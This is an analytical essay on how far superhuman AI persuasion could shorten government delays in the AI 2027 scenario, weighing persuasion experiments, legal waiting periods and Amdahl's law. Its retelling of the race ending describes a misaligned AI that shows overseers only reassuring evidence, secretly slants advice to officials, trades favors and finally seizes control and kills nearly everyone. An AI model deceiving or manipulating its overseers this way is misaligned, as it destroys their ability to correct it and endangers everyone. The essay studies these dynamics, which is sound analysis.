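# Delays that persuasion cannot shorten: veto points, legal waiting periods, elections, courts and capacity in the AI 2027 scenario

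## The objection and the scenario it answers

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as a story. It follows a fictional American company month by month as its AI systems pass human ability, and it has two endings. In the "race" ending, a superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, wins control of the US government, mainly by giving officials good advice and lobbying them well. This raises the question of how much faster government would move if an AI could convince everyone who is open to persuasion.

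A new policy is delayed partly by people who have yet to agree to it, and partly by legal waiting periods, fixed election dates, court calendars, and the time needed for hiring and construction. Delays of the second kind last just as long when everyone is in favor. *Friction* here means anything that puts time between wanting a policy and having it in effect. The objection to *AI 2027* is that a superhuman persuader, an AI that changes people's minds better than the best humans do, removes only some of this friction. The reply, which deserves equal weight, is that people write the rules and can waive them, so an AI that persuades the right people may avoid the wait.

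### The race ending, October 2027 to 2030

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's text to make it readable. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They present the scenario as their best guess at one future among many, and they give more weight to the years through 2026 than to later ones.

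The company in the story is OpenBrain. By September 2027 its system Agent-4 does AI research better than any human, but it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals other than those its developers tried to give it. In October a whistleblower leaks an internal memo about this to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

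In November Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 works out what evidence would alarm or reassure the committee and arranges for only reassuring evidence to appear. The committee grants it more autonomy, including over lobbying and defense work. China's leader, now frightened, offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, but the President lets the race continue. By December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders talk to Agent-5 directly, most of them for hours a day. Agent-5 slants its advice and trades favors between offices. AI 2027 describes December as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control.

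During 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the US. Both countries set up special economic zones (SEZs), where AI plans production and ordinary regulation does not apply, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two governments agree to stop the arms buildup and replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, though the real bargain is between the AIs. More zones open around the world. In early 2030 Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into areas where people still live, and in the middle of the year it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

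The government in this story undergoes policy capture, which means that an outsider gains lasting control over what a government decides while its offices and procedures stay formally in place. The committee votes in October, and the authors think the government has probably lost control by the new year, but the zones, the weapons and the deal with China take another two and a half years.

In AI 2027, Agent-5 could attempt an open coup in December 2027, but humans might still manage to shut it down, so it works within the existing political establishment and mostly follows the rules. The objection has force because Agent-5, unlike an AI that ignored the law, therefore has a reason to care about legal waiting periods, at least while anyone is still watching.

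AI 2027 does include some delays. In late 2026, the Defense Department's purchasing process delays its use of OpenBrain's systems. Even in 2028, with Agent-5 advising much of Washington, new medicines move through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at record speed that is still "excruciatingly slow". In the zones, however, red tape goes away, and the scenario names neither the official who waives it nor the law that allows it. The only reason it gives for removing delays for factories but not for drugs is the military emergency.

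### What the authors assume about persuasion

In its race ending, *AI 2027* depicts "ordinary corporate politics and ordinary lobbying", done very well. Readers could easily mistake this for mind control, but a note on "superpersuasion" on the scenario's website says that the scenario deliberately avoids claiming a superintelligence could convince any human of anything. The note says this might be possible, but it is uncertain whether it would work even on a typical individual, so the scenario leaves it out. Unlike any human lobbyist, Agent-5 gives better advice than anyone else, gives it sooner, and can produce arguments for trusting it faster than critics can produce arguments against.

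They add that the story would make sense as written even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, strategy and charm as a typical corporate lobbyist.

This is a strong claim. If it is right, doubts about whether superhuman persuasion is possible do not undermine the scenario, because the plot does not need such persuasion. The members of the Oversight Committee had already decided that things were probably fine, many officials already believed the case for trusting Agent-5, and fear of China provided much of the remaining motivation. But typical corporate lobbyists already exist in large numbers, and they spend years on bills, rules and permits. If lobbying of that quality is enough, the speed of the story has to come from the arms race, from a President who is on the company's side, and from procedures that happen to be short or that somebody cuts short. Whether the procedures are that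 short is a question about law and administration, which an assumption about Agent-5's persuasiveness does not settle.

A note in the printed edition also complicates the objection. Kokotajlo and colleagues write there that Agent-5, at this stage, cares far more about reliability than speed. It would lose almost nothing by colonizing space a few years later, whereas a rash move might let humans stop it for good. An AI this patient can wait out a delay, so the delay protects people only if something happens in the meantime, for instance if researchers find proof of the misalignment or voters replace the President.

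### The argument about friction

Alberto Romero made an early case against the scenario's pace in his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge (2025). He found the forecast for 2025 and 2026 largely convincing, apart from its low assessment of Chinese researchers, but he disagrees with what follows. He argues that being able to do everything better than the best humans is different from actually doing it in the world, and that superintelligence is far short of omnipotence. Once intelligence stops being scarce, "the bottleneck for effective change doesn't disappear; it moves somewhere else". He says the new bottleneck could be political, geopolitical, social, cultural, psychological, logistical, economic or bureaucratic. He grants that some of these may not matter, but doubts that an AI or its owners could remove the rest by "lobbying convincingly".

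Two weeks after the scenario came out, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion more systematically in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products, and both of these from adoption and diffusion, the spread of a technology through society. Each stage has its own speed limit, which is severe where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend, and found that most still ran on decades-old statistical techniques. A tool for predicting sepsis shows why institutions hesitate. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Outside such fields, the limit is how fast organizations can reorganize. Factories had electric power for nearly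 40 years before it showed up in productivity statistics, because the gains came only when owners redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Experiments can test this prediction, but the race ending hardly depends on it. The officials who rely on Agent-5 believe they are serving their own interests, and in the short run they are, because those who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. The essay's exclusion of military AI matters more here, because from 2028 onward the military is the main way Agent-5 gains power.

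The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replied later in 2025. It argued mainly that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but in a study the reply cites, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions without waiting for their hospitals. The reply adds that only three groups of adopters matter to the story: the AI laboratories, the government (above all politicians and their staff) and the military. The laboratories face little regulation and use their own newest models at once. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, more than a year before anything similar happens in the scenario. The reply says laboratories that have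 a superintelligence can use it to deal with the remaining obstacles, for things "like influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape". The group concedes that industry, with its robots and factories, has more barriers to adoption, but does not consider them insurmountable.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not accept these figures as evidence of rapid diffusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they point out that surveys of doctors count the transcription of dictated notes as AI use. Only about 12% of doctors in one 2024 survey had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. They also feel that the reply does not address their argument. They argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so an AI cannot overcome those limits by improving its own design.

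On the use of *advice*, the AI Futures Project has the stronger argument. A senator can consult a chatbot without anyone's approval, and no agency has to redesign anything first. Its argument on red tape is much weaker. The reply mentions influence over bureaucracies in passing but does not say which rules an official could lift, or how long lifting them would take. One of its own examples shows why these details matter. It recalls the suspicion, which the government denied, that staff used a chatbot to work out the US tariffs of April 2025. If they did, the chatbot's formula became policy quickly because the President imposed those tariffs by executive order, without a vote in Congress. An equally persuasive formula that needed a new act of Congress would have taken much longer to become policy.

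### A narrower objection

The objection about the structure of government is narrower than the claim that AI spreads slowly. If every official in Washington started using Agent-5 on the same morning, trusted it, and took its advice, that claim would be false, but a sixty-day legal waiting period would still last sixty days unless someone with the authority to shorten it did so.

Keeping the two apart also avoids misusing Narayanan and Kapoor's work. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, both camps agree that AI able to do virtually everything top humans can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade. They also agree that the normal-technology view would then have failed or stopped being useful. Because the race ending assumes AI of this kind, nobody can rebut it just by citing that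 view. An objection to the later chapters has to hold even if Agent-5 exists and everyone in power is using it.

Other critics come closer to the structural point. Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, argues that the main barrier to AI breakthroughs in public agencies is their structures and habits, such as excessive risk management and rigid hierarchies, rather than a lack of interest in new tools. But much of what she describes is habit, which a determined leader can order people to change. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that speculative writers treat advanced AI as an alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent, that will "dissolve the dross and cruft of human institutions". This criticism fits the economic zones of *AI 2027* fairly well, but it fits the capture of Washington less well, because the institutions there survive and are worth capturing for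 the valid decisions they still issue.

To see how much a persuader could speed up, it helps to sort delay by its cause. A wedding has all four kinds.

- *Delay from disagreement* is time lost because someone whose consent is needed has not given it. One half of the couple has yet to say yes.
- *Delay from work* is the time that drafting, analysis, review and other mental labor take. Somebody has to draw up the guest list and the seating plan.
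- *Delay fixed by law* is a waiting period or calendar date that runs even when everyone agrees, unless a legal exception applies. In Texas a couple must generally wait 72 hours between getting a marriage license and holding the ceremony, though a judge can waive the wait.
- *Physical delay* is the time that construction, manufacture, transport, training or biological tests take. The guests have to fly in, and a tailor has to sew the dress.

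Persuasion can directly shorten delays caused by disagreement. Agent-5 can also think fast, which shortens delays caused by mental labor. An AI that drafts a thousand-page regulation overnight saves months without changing anyone's mind. Neither ability makes 72 hours pass sooner, but an AI that can persuade the judge to waive the waiting period does not have to wait. In its simplest form, the reply to the objection is that a waiver makes a delay fixed by law depend on one person's consent. How many legal delays an AI could avoid this way depends on how many rules have a judge who can waive them, how much the law lets the judge waive, and who can overrule the decision. Consent can also shorten physical delays by bringing in more money and more crews, but only up to a point.

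Under this sorting, the officials who panic, crowds who protest, investors who doubt and workers who distrust an alien mind in Romero's list of eight frictions are mostly cases of disagreement, which a superhuman persuader is good at overcoming. His bureaucratic friction is a joke about paperwork so heavy that only a second superintelligence could file it. That is delay from work, and OpenBrain has a second superintelligence because it runs 400,000 copies of Agent-5. Only the logistical friction, building robots, is plainly physical. None of the eight is a wait that the law imposes. Romero may well be right about inertia in general, but the structural objection needs evidence that he does not supply.

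### The legal instruments

How long a policy takes depends heavily on the legal form it needs, and in the United States five forms matter most here. A *statute* is a law made by Congress. The House and the Senate must pass the same text, and the President normally signs it, though two thirds of each chamber can override a veto. A *regulation* is a binding rule that a federal agency issues under a power a statute gives it, usually after publishing a draft for public comment. An *executive order* is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch. It needs no vote and can take effect the same day, but it must rest on a power granted by the Constitution or a statute. It cannot repeal a statute, and the next President can revoke it. A *contract* binds only the parties who sign it, and they can amend it whenever they both agree, within the limits of purchasing law and the agency's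 budget. A *treaty*, in American constitutional usage, is an international agreement that needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. Presidents also make many agreements with other countries without that vote.

*AI 2027* specifies the legal instrument behind a government action in only a few places. The Oversight Committee is created by amending OpenBrain's existing contract with the Defense Department, an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from much of ordinary purchasing law. In the story's other ending, in which the committee votes to slow down, the President moves the computing power of rival companies to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives him powers over industry. A note explains that this is legally possible because the heads of those companies cooperate, bringing no lawsuits and accepting token payments. In both cases the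 power already exists and the people who could hold things up have agreed. Nearly all the delay would have come from disagreement, so little remains. The scenario names no instrument for the special economic zones or for the 2029 deal with China.

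## What AI persuasion has been shown to do

An AI that could persuade every reluctant official overnight would eliminate only the delays caused by disagreement. Researchers have found that AI is better at changing people's minds than human experts are. But nearly all the participants were members of the public who had signed up for online studies, while AI 2027 depends on senators, generals and cabinet secretaries.

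### AI against debate champions and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding contest so far between AI and human persuaders. In the first of its four experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

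The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters for the human side, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research each and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Another experiment used 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

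| Persuader | Average shift toward the policy, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

After allowing for chance, the researchers found no one among 275 human persuaders who beat the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human.

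Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to the amount of information an AI can deliver. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation under those limits, compared with about 37 without them. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims closely predicted how much people changed their views. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell them apart.

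Moving a slider costs participants nothing, so the last experiment used real money. The AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Both tried to persuade participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the researchers went back to the participants. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

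This fading matters more the longer a decision takes. A senator who votes tomorrow has to stay persuaded for only a day, but supporters of a regulation that takes a year have to stay persuaded throughout. Agent-5 could talk to the same people every day, though Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, also pointed to information as the cause. It collected 76,977 responses from British adults who had discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques that human campaigners value, such as recasting an argument in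 the listener's moral terms, did worse than that general instruction. Giving the model information about the individual listener added less than half a point on average.

That last result is some evidence against the popular idea of an AI that knows exactly which words will work on each person. Agent-5 would know a great deal about every official it advises, but on this evidence that knowledge would add little to its arguments about policy. The knowledge might be far more useful for working out what each official would accept in a trade.

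The same project found that a conversation moved people 41–52% more than a 200-word message written by the same AI. But *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports on experiments in which long conversations and tailored messages did no better than a single basic argument. The advantage of conversation over written messages is therefore less certain than the advantage of AI over humans in conversation.

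Results with current models can only set a minimum for how persuasive a superintelligence might be, and that minimum has been rising. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that a chatbot was no more persuasive than a campaign video lasting 30 to 60 seconds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reported a similar comparison with newer models, in which the AI was more persuasive.

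The method used in the *Levers* project works when people sit through a long, dense political discussion. Hackenburg and colleagues did not know how many people would do so outside a paid study, and they thought this was perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they divided 3,160 people into three groups. They gave one group's chatbot hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot, and one of them had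 a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, that amounts to about 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, although the covert effect was statistically significant across the full set of questions.

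Much of the problem was that basic income rarely came up. The researchers had chosen it because it relates to jobs and money, and when too few openings appeared, they added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Even so, 40% of the treatment group never saw the argument. Those who did usually saw a couple of sentences in a response about something else, and people whose habits exposed them to more of these passages were no more persuaded. The treatment group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and was slightly less willing to keep using it.

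The shortage of chances to raise the subject does not carry over to Washington, because a senator who asks Agent-5 whether to support a bill has raised it herself, and the answer can be as long as she will read. The users' suspicion might carry over, since Agent-5 also slants its advice in secret and the voters noticed a slant from a handful of mentions. But the voters knew they were in a study that might expose them to persuasion, the effect was small, and Velez and colleagues used an instruction to an existing model, which is a crude method compared with anything in the scenario.

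### Officials are a different audience

Unlike a participant who moves 13 points on a slider, a senator who changes her vote has to explain it to her voters, her party's leaders and her donors, and her opponent will use her old speeches against her at the next election. Her staff's job includes checking whether any of the 37 claims are false. She may also believe every claim and still vote no because the bill would close a factory in her state.

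There is some evidence that this difference matters even for ordinary people. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI to persuade people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. The AI succeeded, but they found no correlation between its effects on attitudes and its effects on behavior. An AI's skill at changing attitudes therefore may not predict its skill at winning votes.

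Party loyalty also seems harder to change than opinions about policy. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the effect of an average political advertisement, but well below the 13 points above. The comparison is rough because the conversations were shorter and the questions were different. Elected politicians presumably have stronger party loyalties than the average voter, so they may be harder to move.

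The closest thing to a test of AI persuasion on real politicians used GPT-3, a model from 2020. Researchers at Cornell University sent constituent letters, some written by people and some by GPT-3, to more than 7,100 state legislators, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. The legislators answered both kinds at almost the same rate on gun control and health policy. On education, they answered the AI's letters more often, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. A reply shows that the office took the letter for a real one, but not that anyone changed position.

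No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether an AI can change the position of a legislator or government official. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) studies a similar subject through a game in which online participants act as city managers and revise their forecasts after advice from an AI or a human expert, but their forecasts have no effect on a real city.

*Limits of Lobbying* cites two earlier experiments with human lobbyists, neither of which found that policy expertise alone reliably changes what legislators do. This is a reason for caution about how far Agent-5's expertise would sway them. In one of the experiments, lobbying a legislator's staff changed the legislator's position only when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner. Agent-5 cannot do that, but in the scenario it is better company than any human, so it might still win staffers over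 socially.

### Beliefs, bargains and habits

An AI can get an official to say yes in at least three ways. It can change what she believes, for instance about how soon China will have a new weapon. It can find a bargain that changes what she gains by agreeing, without changing her beliefs. Or it can become the adviser whose recommendations she accepts by habit.

Almost all the experiments measure whether AI can change people's beliefs. AI 2027 relies mostly on the other two kinds of influence, although Agent-5 does change beliefs when it alarms the military about China. Evidence that people are hard to argue out of their opinions therefore doesn't refute the scenario, and an AI that beats debate champions gives it only limited support.

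In the scenario, Agent-5 helps officials strike bargains by telling one what another wants and adding that "maybe if we worked with her, she would go along with our agenda". Party leaders in Congress also broker deals, but they don't know what every member would accept and don't have time to find out. Congress has 535 voting members, or 142,845 possible pairs, and OpenBrain runs enough copies of Agent-5 to assign two to each pair. An adviser that most members already confide in would also know things that no party leader does. It would still need something to trade, and each side would have to trust the other to deliver. Nobody has run an experiment on AI as a broker between politicians, so the case for this route rests on what human brokers do and on the plausible guess that an AI could do more of it.

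An AI can also change incentives by making the public seem to care. In June 2025, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing rules to phase down gas heaters, air-quality regulators in Southern California voted 7–5 against the rules and sent them back to a committee with no date for their return. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that a consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for such campaigns. Agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and three of the five who replied knew nothing about their letters. The consultant credited the platform with changing the outcome, but did so in a sponsored article, and CiviClick denies using AI in this campaign. The case is weak evidence about AI, but it shows how a flood of comments can slow a government down.

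Some officials already use AI as an adviser. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with a chatbot to structure his thoughts. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes how AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, then asked his ministry for the prompts and was told that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. If using a chatbot to structure a minister's thoughts does not count as official use, the public has little chance of finding out what shaped them.

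AlgorithmWatch also points to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too easily. An official may accept a wrong finding without checking it, or fail to look for a problem because the machine did not mention one. Nobody knows how common this is among ministers. In the group's own small tests, chatbots sometimes changed their answer to suit the intended reader. In one test, researchers asked which policy the evidence most strongly supported, and the answer reversed when they changed the politician they were writing for from the center-left to the center-right. Similar changes had no such effect in other tests.

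An adviser that only agrees has no influence of its own. Agent-5 would have to do something harder, and could give excellent, agreeable advice on a hundred questions while slanting its answer to one. An official who checked a few answers at random would probably find nothing wrong. By mid-2028 in AI 2027, the authorities "almost always accept its recommendations". This seems to be the most believable of the three routes, because it only requires officials to stop checking.

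Governments can switch AI advisers, however. The British government's chatbot, Redbox, had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, but by October the government was closing it down, partly because many departments could now use a free commercial product. Officials still used chatbots but switched supplier. In AI 2027, Agent-5 is harder to replace because no alternative is nearly as good, and losing access would feel to its users partly like being "abandoned by your best friend".

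### The hours in an official's day

Agent-5's 400,000 copies would be enough to assign more than 700 to each member of Congress. They could meet with every member on the same afternoon, whereas a lobbying firm has to hold its meetings one after another. This could shorten a campaign to win over Congress from months to the time it takes to persuade the slowest member. But 700 copies could not talk to a member 700 times as much as one could, because she has limited time to listen.

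AI beat the debaters by writing faster, but that advantage is limited by how fast people read. A debater wrote about 34 words a minute and adults read roughly 240, so a faster writer could present more in the same time. Today's chatbots already write faster than anyone can read. Thinking a hundred times faster would help Agent-5 choose better claims, but the senator could not take in more of them. Extra claims also have diminishing returns. Going from 12 to 37 per conversation added only about 4 points.

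Unlike the participants in these experiments, officials also hear from the other side. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which a ruling group needs majority support and can spend resources to shift public opinion. A group with no rival tends to move the public toward an even split, because a small push is then enough to win support for whatever policy it wants next. When two opposed groups take turns in power, an even split is just as convenient for the opponent, so each group also has a reason to push opinion to where the other cannot easily reverse it. The model contains no data and concerns voters, but it illustrates how a persuader's gains can depend on who else has the same tool. In the scenario, hardly anyone else has it, because access to Agent-5 is restricted and China's AI, the only other one that understands what Agent-5 is doing, makes a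 deal with it.

Officials' lack of time can even help Agent-5. A senator who cannot read every memo will ask for summaries, and if Agent-5 writes them, it chooses how to present the opposing case. Her staff, her party and the agencies may be asking Agent-5 as well. AlgorithmWatch warns that apparent consensus among officials may come from chatbots giving similar answers to similar questions. Limited attention therefore constrains Agent-5 most at the beginning, while officials still read for themselves and ask people who do not use Agent-5.

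## How much time persuasion alone can save

Even if Agent-5 overcame every limit the experiments found, the time it saved would depend on how much of the usual delay comes from disagreement.

Let *p* be the share of a process that is delay from disagreement, and suppose persuasion makes that share *s* times faster. If the process used to take one unit of time, the part that persuasion does not affect still takes 1 − *p*, while the rest shrinks from *p* to *p*/*s*. The whole process becomes faster by a factor of

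1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As the persuader improves, *p*/*s* approaches zero, but the speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*). If half of the delay is disagreement, even a perfect persuader can only double the speed.

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, was answering people who expected great gains from connecting many processors. He pointed out that about 40% of the instructions a computer carried out were housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. A specialized machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit the speedup to five to seven times, however many processors did the rest. The formula now known as Amdahl's law came after his paper.

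### An invented approval that takes 100 weeks

In an example with made-up figures, an approval takes 100 weeks in four consecutive steps: 40 weeks of disagreement, 30 of drafting and analysis, 20 of legally required waiting, and 10 of physical set-up.

| What the AI achieves | Weeks left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1 |
| Everyone agrees at once | 60 | 1.7 times |
| Drafting and analysis also fall to one week | 31 | 3.2 times |
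| Someone also waives the legal waits | 11 | 9.1 times |

With a persuader that settled disagreements ten times faster than usual, the process would still take 64 weeks, only four more than with a perfect persuader. Whether Agent-5 is very persuasive or irresistible therefore hardly affects how long the process takes.

The table combines three separate powers: persuasion, labor and the legal authority to grant a waiver. Agent-5 lacks that authority, but it may be able to persuade an official who has it. If one person can waive all 20 weeks, persuasion leaves 40 weeks instead of 60, even if humans still do all the drafting. The speed-up then rises from 1.7 times to 2.5. In the formula, the waiver moves 20 weeks into *p*. Much of the dispute between the objection and the reply is about how large *p* becomes when waivers are included.

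The speed-ups in the last column can mislead. The waiver saves 20 weeks, the same as it would have saved at the start, when it would have made the process only 1.25 times faster. It looks like the most powerful step because it makes the process almost three times faster than in the row above. The number of weeks is what matters to anyone hoping that researchers will find proof of the misalignment in time.

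Cutting the drafting to one week also assumes that checking the result doesn't take long. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) describes a checking bottleneck in chip design, where AI agents can produce more candidate designs than engineers and testing tools can examine. The number of candidates then rises while accepted changes fall. Officials who still read a thousand-page regulation before signing it would face the same problem. The one-week figure fits mid-2028 in AI 2027, when the authorities almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations, better than it fits autumn 2027.

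### What carries over from computing

Amdahl's limit applies here too, because it is only arithmetic, but real processes may not even reach it. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that adding AI agents to a team barely sped up tasks whose steps depended on one another, and that even the tasks easiest to divide sped up by much less than the limit allows.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applied similar reasoning to science. In his model, with bottlenecks as strong as those in Amdahl's law, machines that became infinitely good at tasks taking up a third of a research budget would make progress 2.25 times faster. The formula above gives only 1.5 times for the same share, because it doesn't let a laboratory move the money it saves to its remaining tasks. An agency can reassign its analysts in this way, but it cannot spend money to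 shorten a legal waiting period. Jones also found that even extremely good machines cannot speed up research tenfold until they take over about half of the research tasks that people now do. Likewise, an AI trying to speed up government gains more from removing a second kind of delay than from getting better at removing the first.

Amdahl could count instructions, but nobody has measured *p* for government. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) divides the possible causes of slow regulation into technical difficulty, procedure and politics, but reports no hard evidence on how much each contributes. It does give figures for one step, the formal review of draft regulations by a White House office. For the rules with the largest economic effects, this review took an average of 5.8% of the total time in the years sampled. By the formula, abolishing the review would make the process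 about 1.06 times as fast.

That figure probably understates the effect, because the simple formula ignores that one delay in government can cause another. Legal Planet notes that an agency may spend extra time preparing for the review, or write a longer analysis because it expects judges to demand one. If Agent-5 won over the reviewers in advance, some of this defensive drafting would also become unnecessary, even though it looks independent of persuasion.

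The formula also assumes a job of fixed size. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with a more powerful computer usually give it a bigger problem. By letting the problems grow with the machine, his laboratory ran three practical applications more than 1,000 times faster on 1,024 processors than on one. Extra copies of Agent-5 cannot shorten a 60-week approval, but they can run a hundred campaigns at once and finish a hundred approvals in the same 60 weeks. This helps a great deal if the AI needs many policies at once, at least until the approvals start to queue for the same offices, but it doesn't help if the AI needs one particular policy.

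Critics have already applied Amdahl's law to AI 2027, but to the speed of AI research. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that a superintelligent AI researcher would make this research 250 times faster, and a full superintelligence 2,000 times. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that such speedups are impossible because AI would help too little with some parts of the work. Its author explained in the comments that if just 1% of the work does not speed up, the research as a whole can become at most 100 times faster. Commenters replied that the scenario defines these AIs as better than humans at every task the research involves, so no such 1% exists. The author accepted this and withdrew the objection in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*.

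The same reply does not work for government. An AI can be better than humans at every task and still have to wait sixty days, because greater ability does not shorten a legal waiting period. Another comment on the original post gives the scenario's defenders a better argument. People built airplanes far heavier than any bird without speeding up evolution, because they used faster methods. Agent-5 could similarly pursue goals that an executive order can achieve and avoid those that need a statute. The formula describes how fast a given process can go, but an AI that can choose among processes may avoid the slow ones.

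### Steps that run side by side

In the 100-week example, each step begins when the last one ends, so saving a week on any step shortens the total by a week. But many real steps overlap. A factory might need both a 40-week negotiation between its owner and the state and 35 weeks of site preparation before it can open. If both begin on the same day, the factory opens after 40 weeks. If Agent-5 ends the negotiation at once, site preparation still takes 35 weeks, so persuasion saves only five weeks.

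If the two delays were added together, the negotiation would account for 40 of 75 weeks, and the formula would give a speedup of 2.1 times from removing it. The actual speedup is 1.14 times. The formula works only along the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, which sets the length of the whole process.

The critical path can also change when steps finish early or late. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, therefore advises managers in *Critical Path Management* to recalculate the path after every update. GAO's *Best Practice 6* adds that paths nearly as long as the critical one are likely to become critical themselves. In the factory example, site preparation becomes critical as soon as the negotiation ends. A second construction crew could cut that work from 35 weeks to 20, but this would save no time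 overall while the negotiation continued. Persuasion alone saves five weeks, and adding the crew saves another 15, for a total of 20.

For the same reason, a legal wait that nobody notices today can become the main obstacle once everything else is fast. A 20-week waiting period that runs beside 30 weeks of analysis adds nothing to the total, but if AI finishes the analysis in a week, the process still takes 20 weeks because of the waiting period. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a possible real example. In 2020, a key FDA meeting about emergency use of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The FDA has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Fifteen days hardly matter in a drug review that lasts many months, but here they could account for at most about half of the delay, during which thousands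 of people were dying.

### A test for sorting delays

Two questions help to sort any delay.

1. Would it remain if everyone whose consent is needed agreed today? If not, it is delay from disagreement, and a good enough persuader can remove it.
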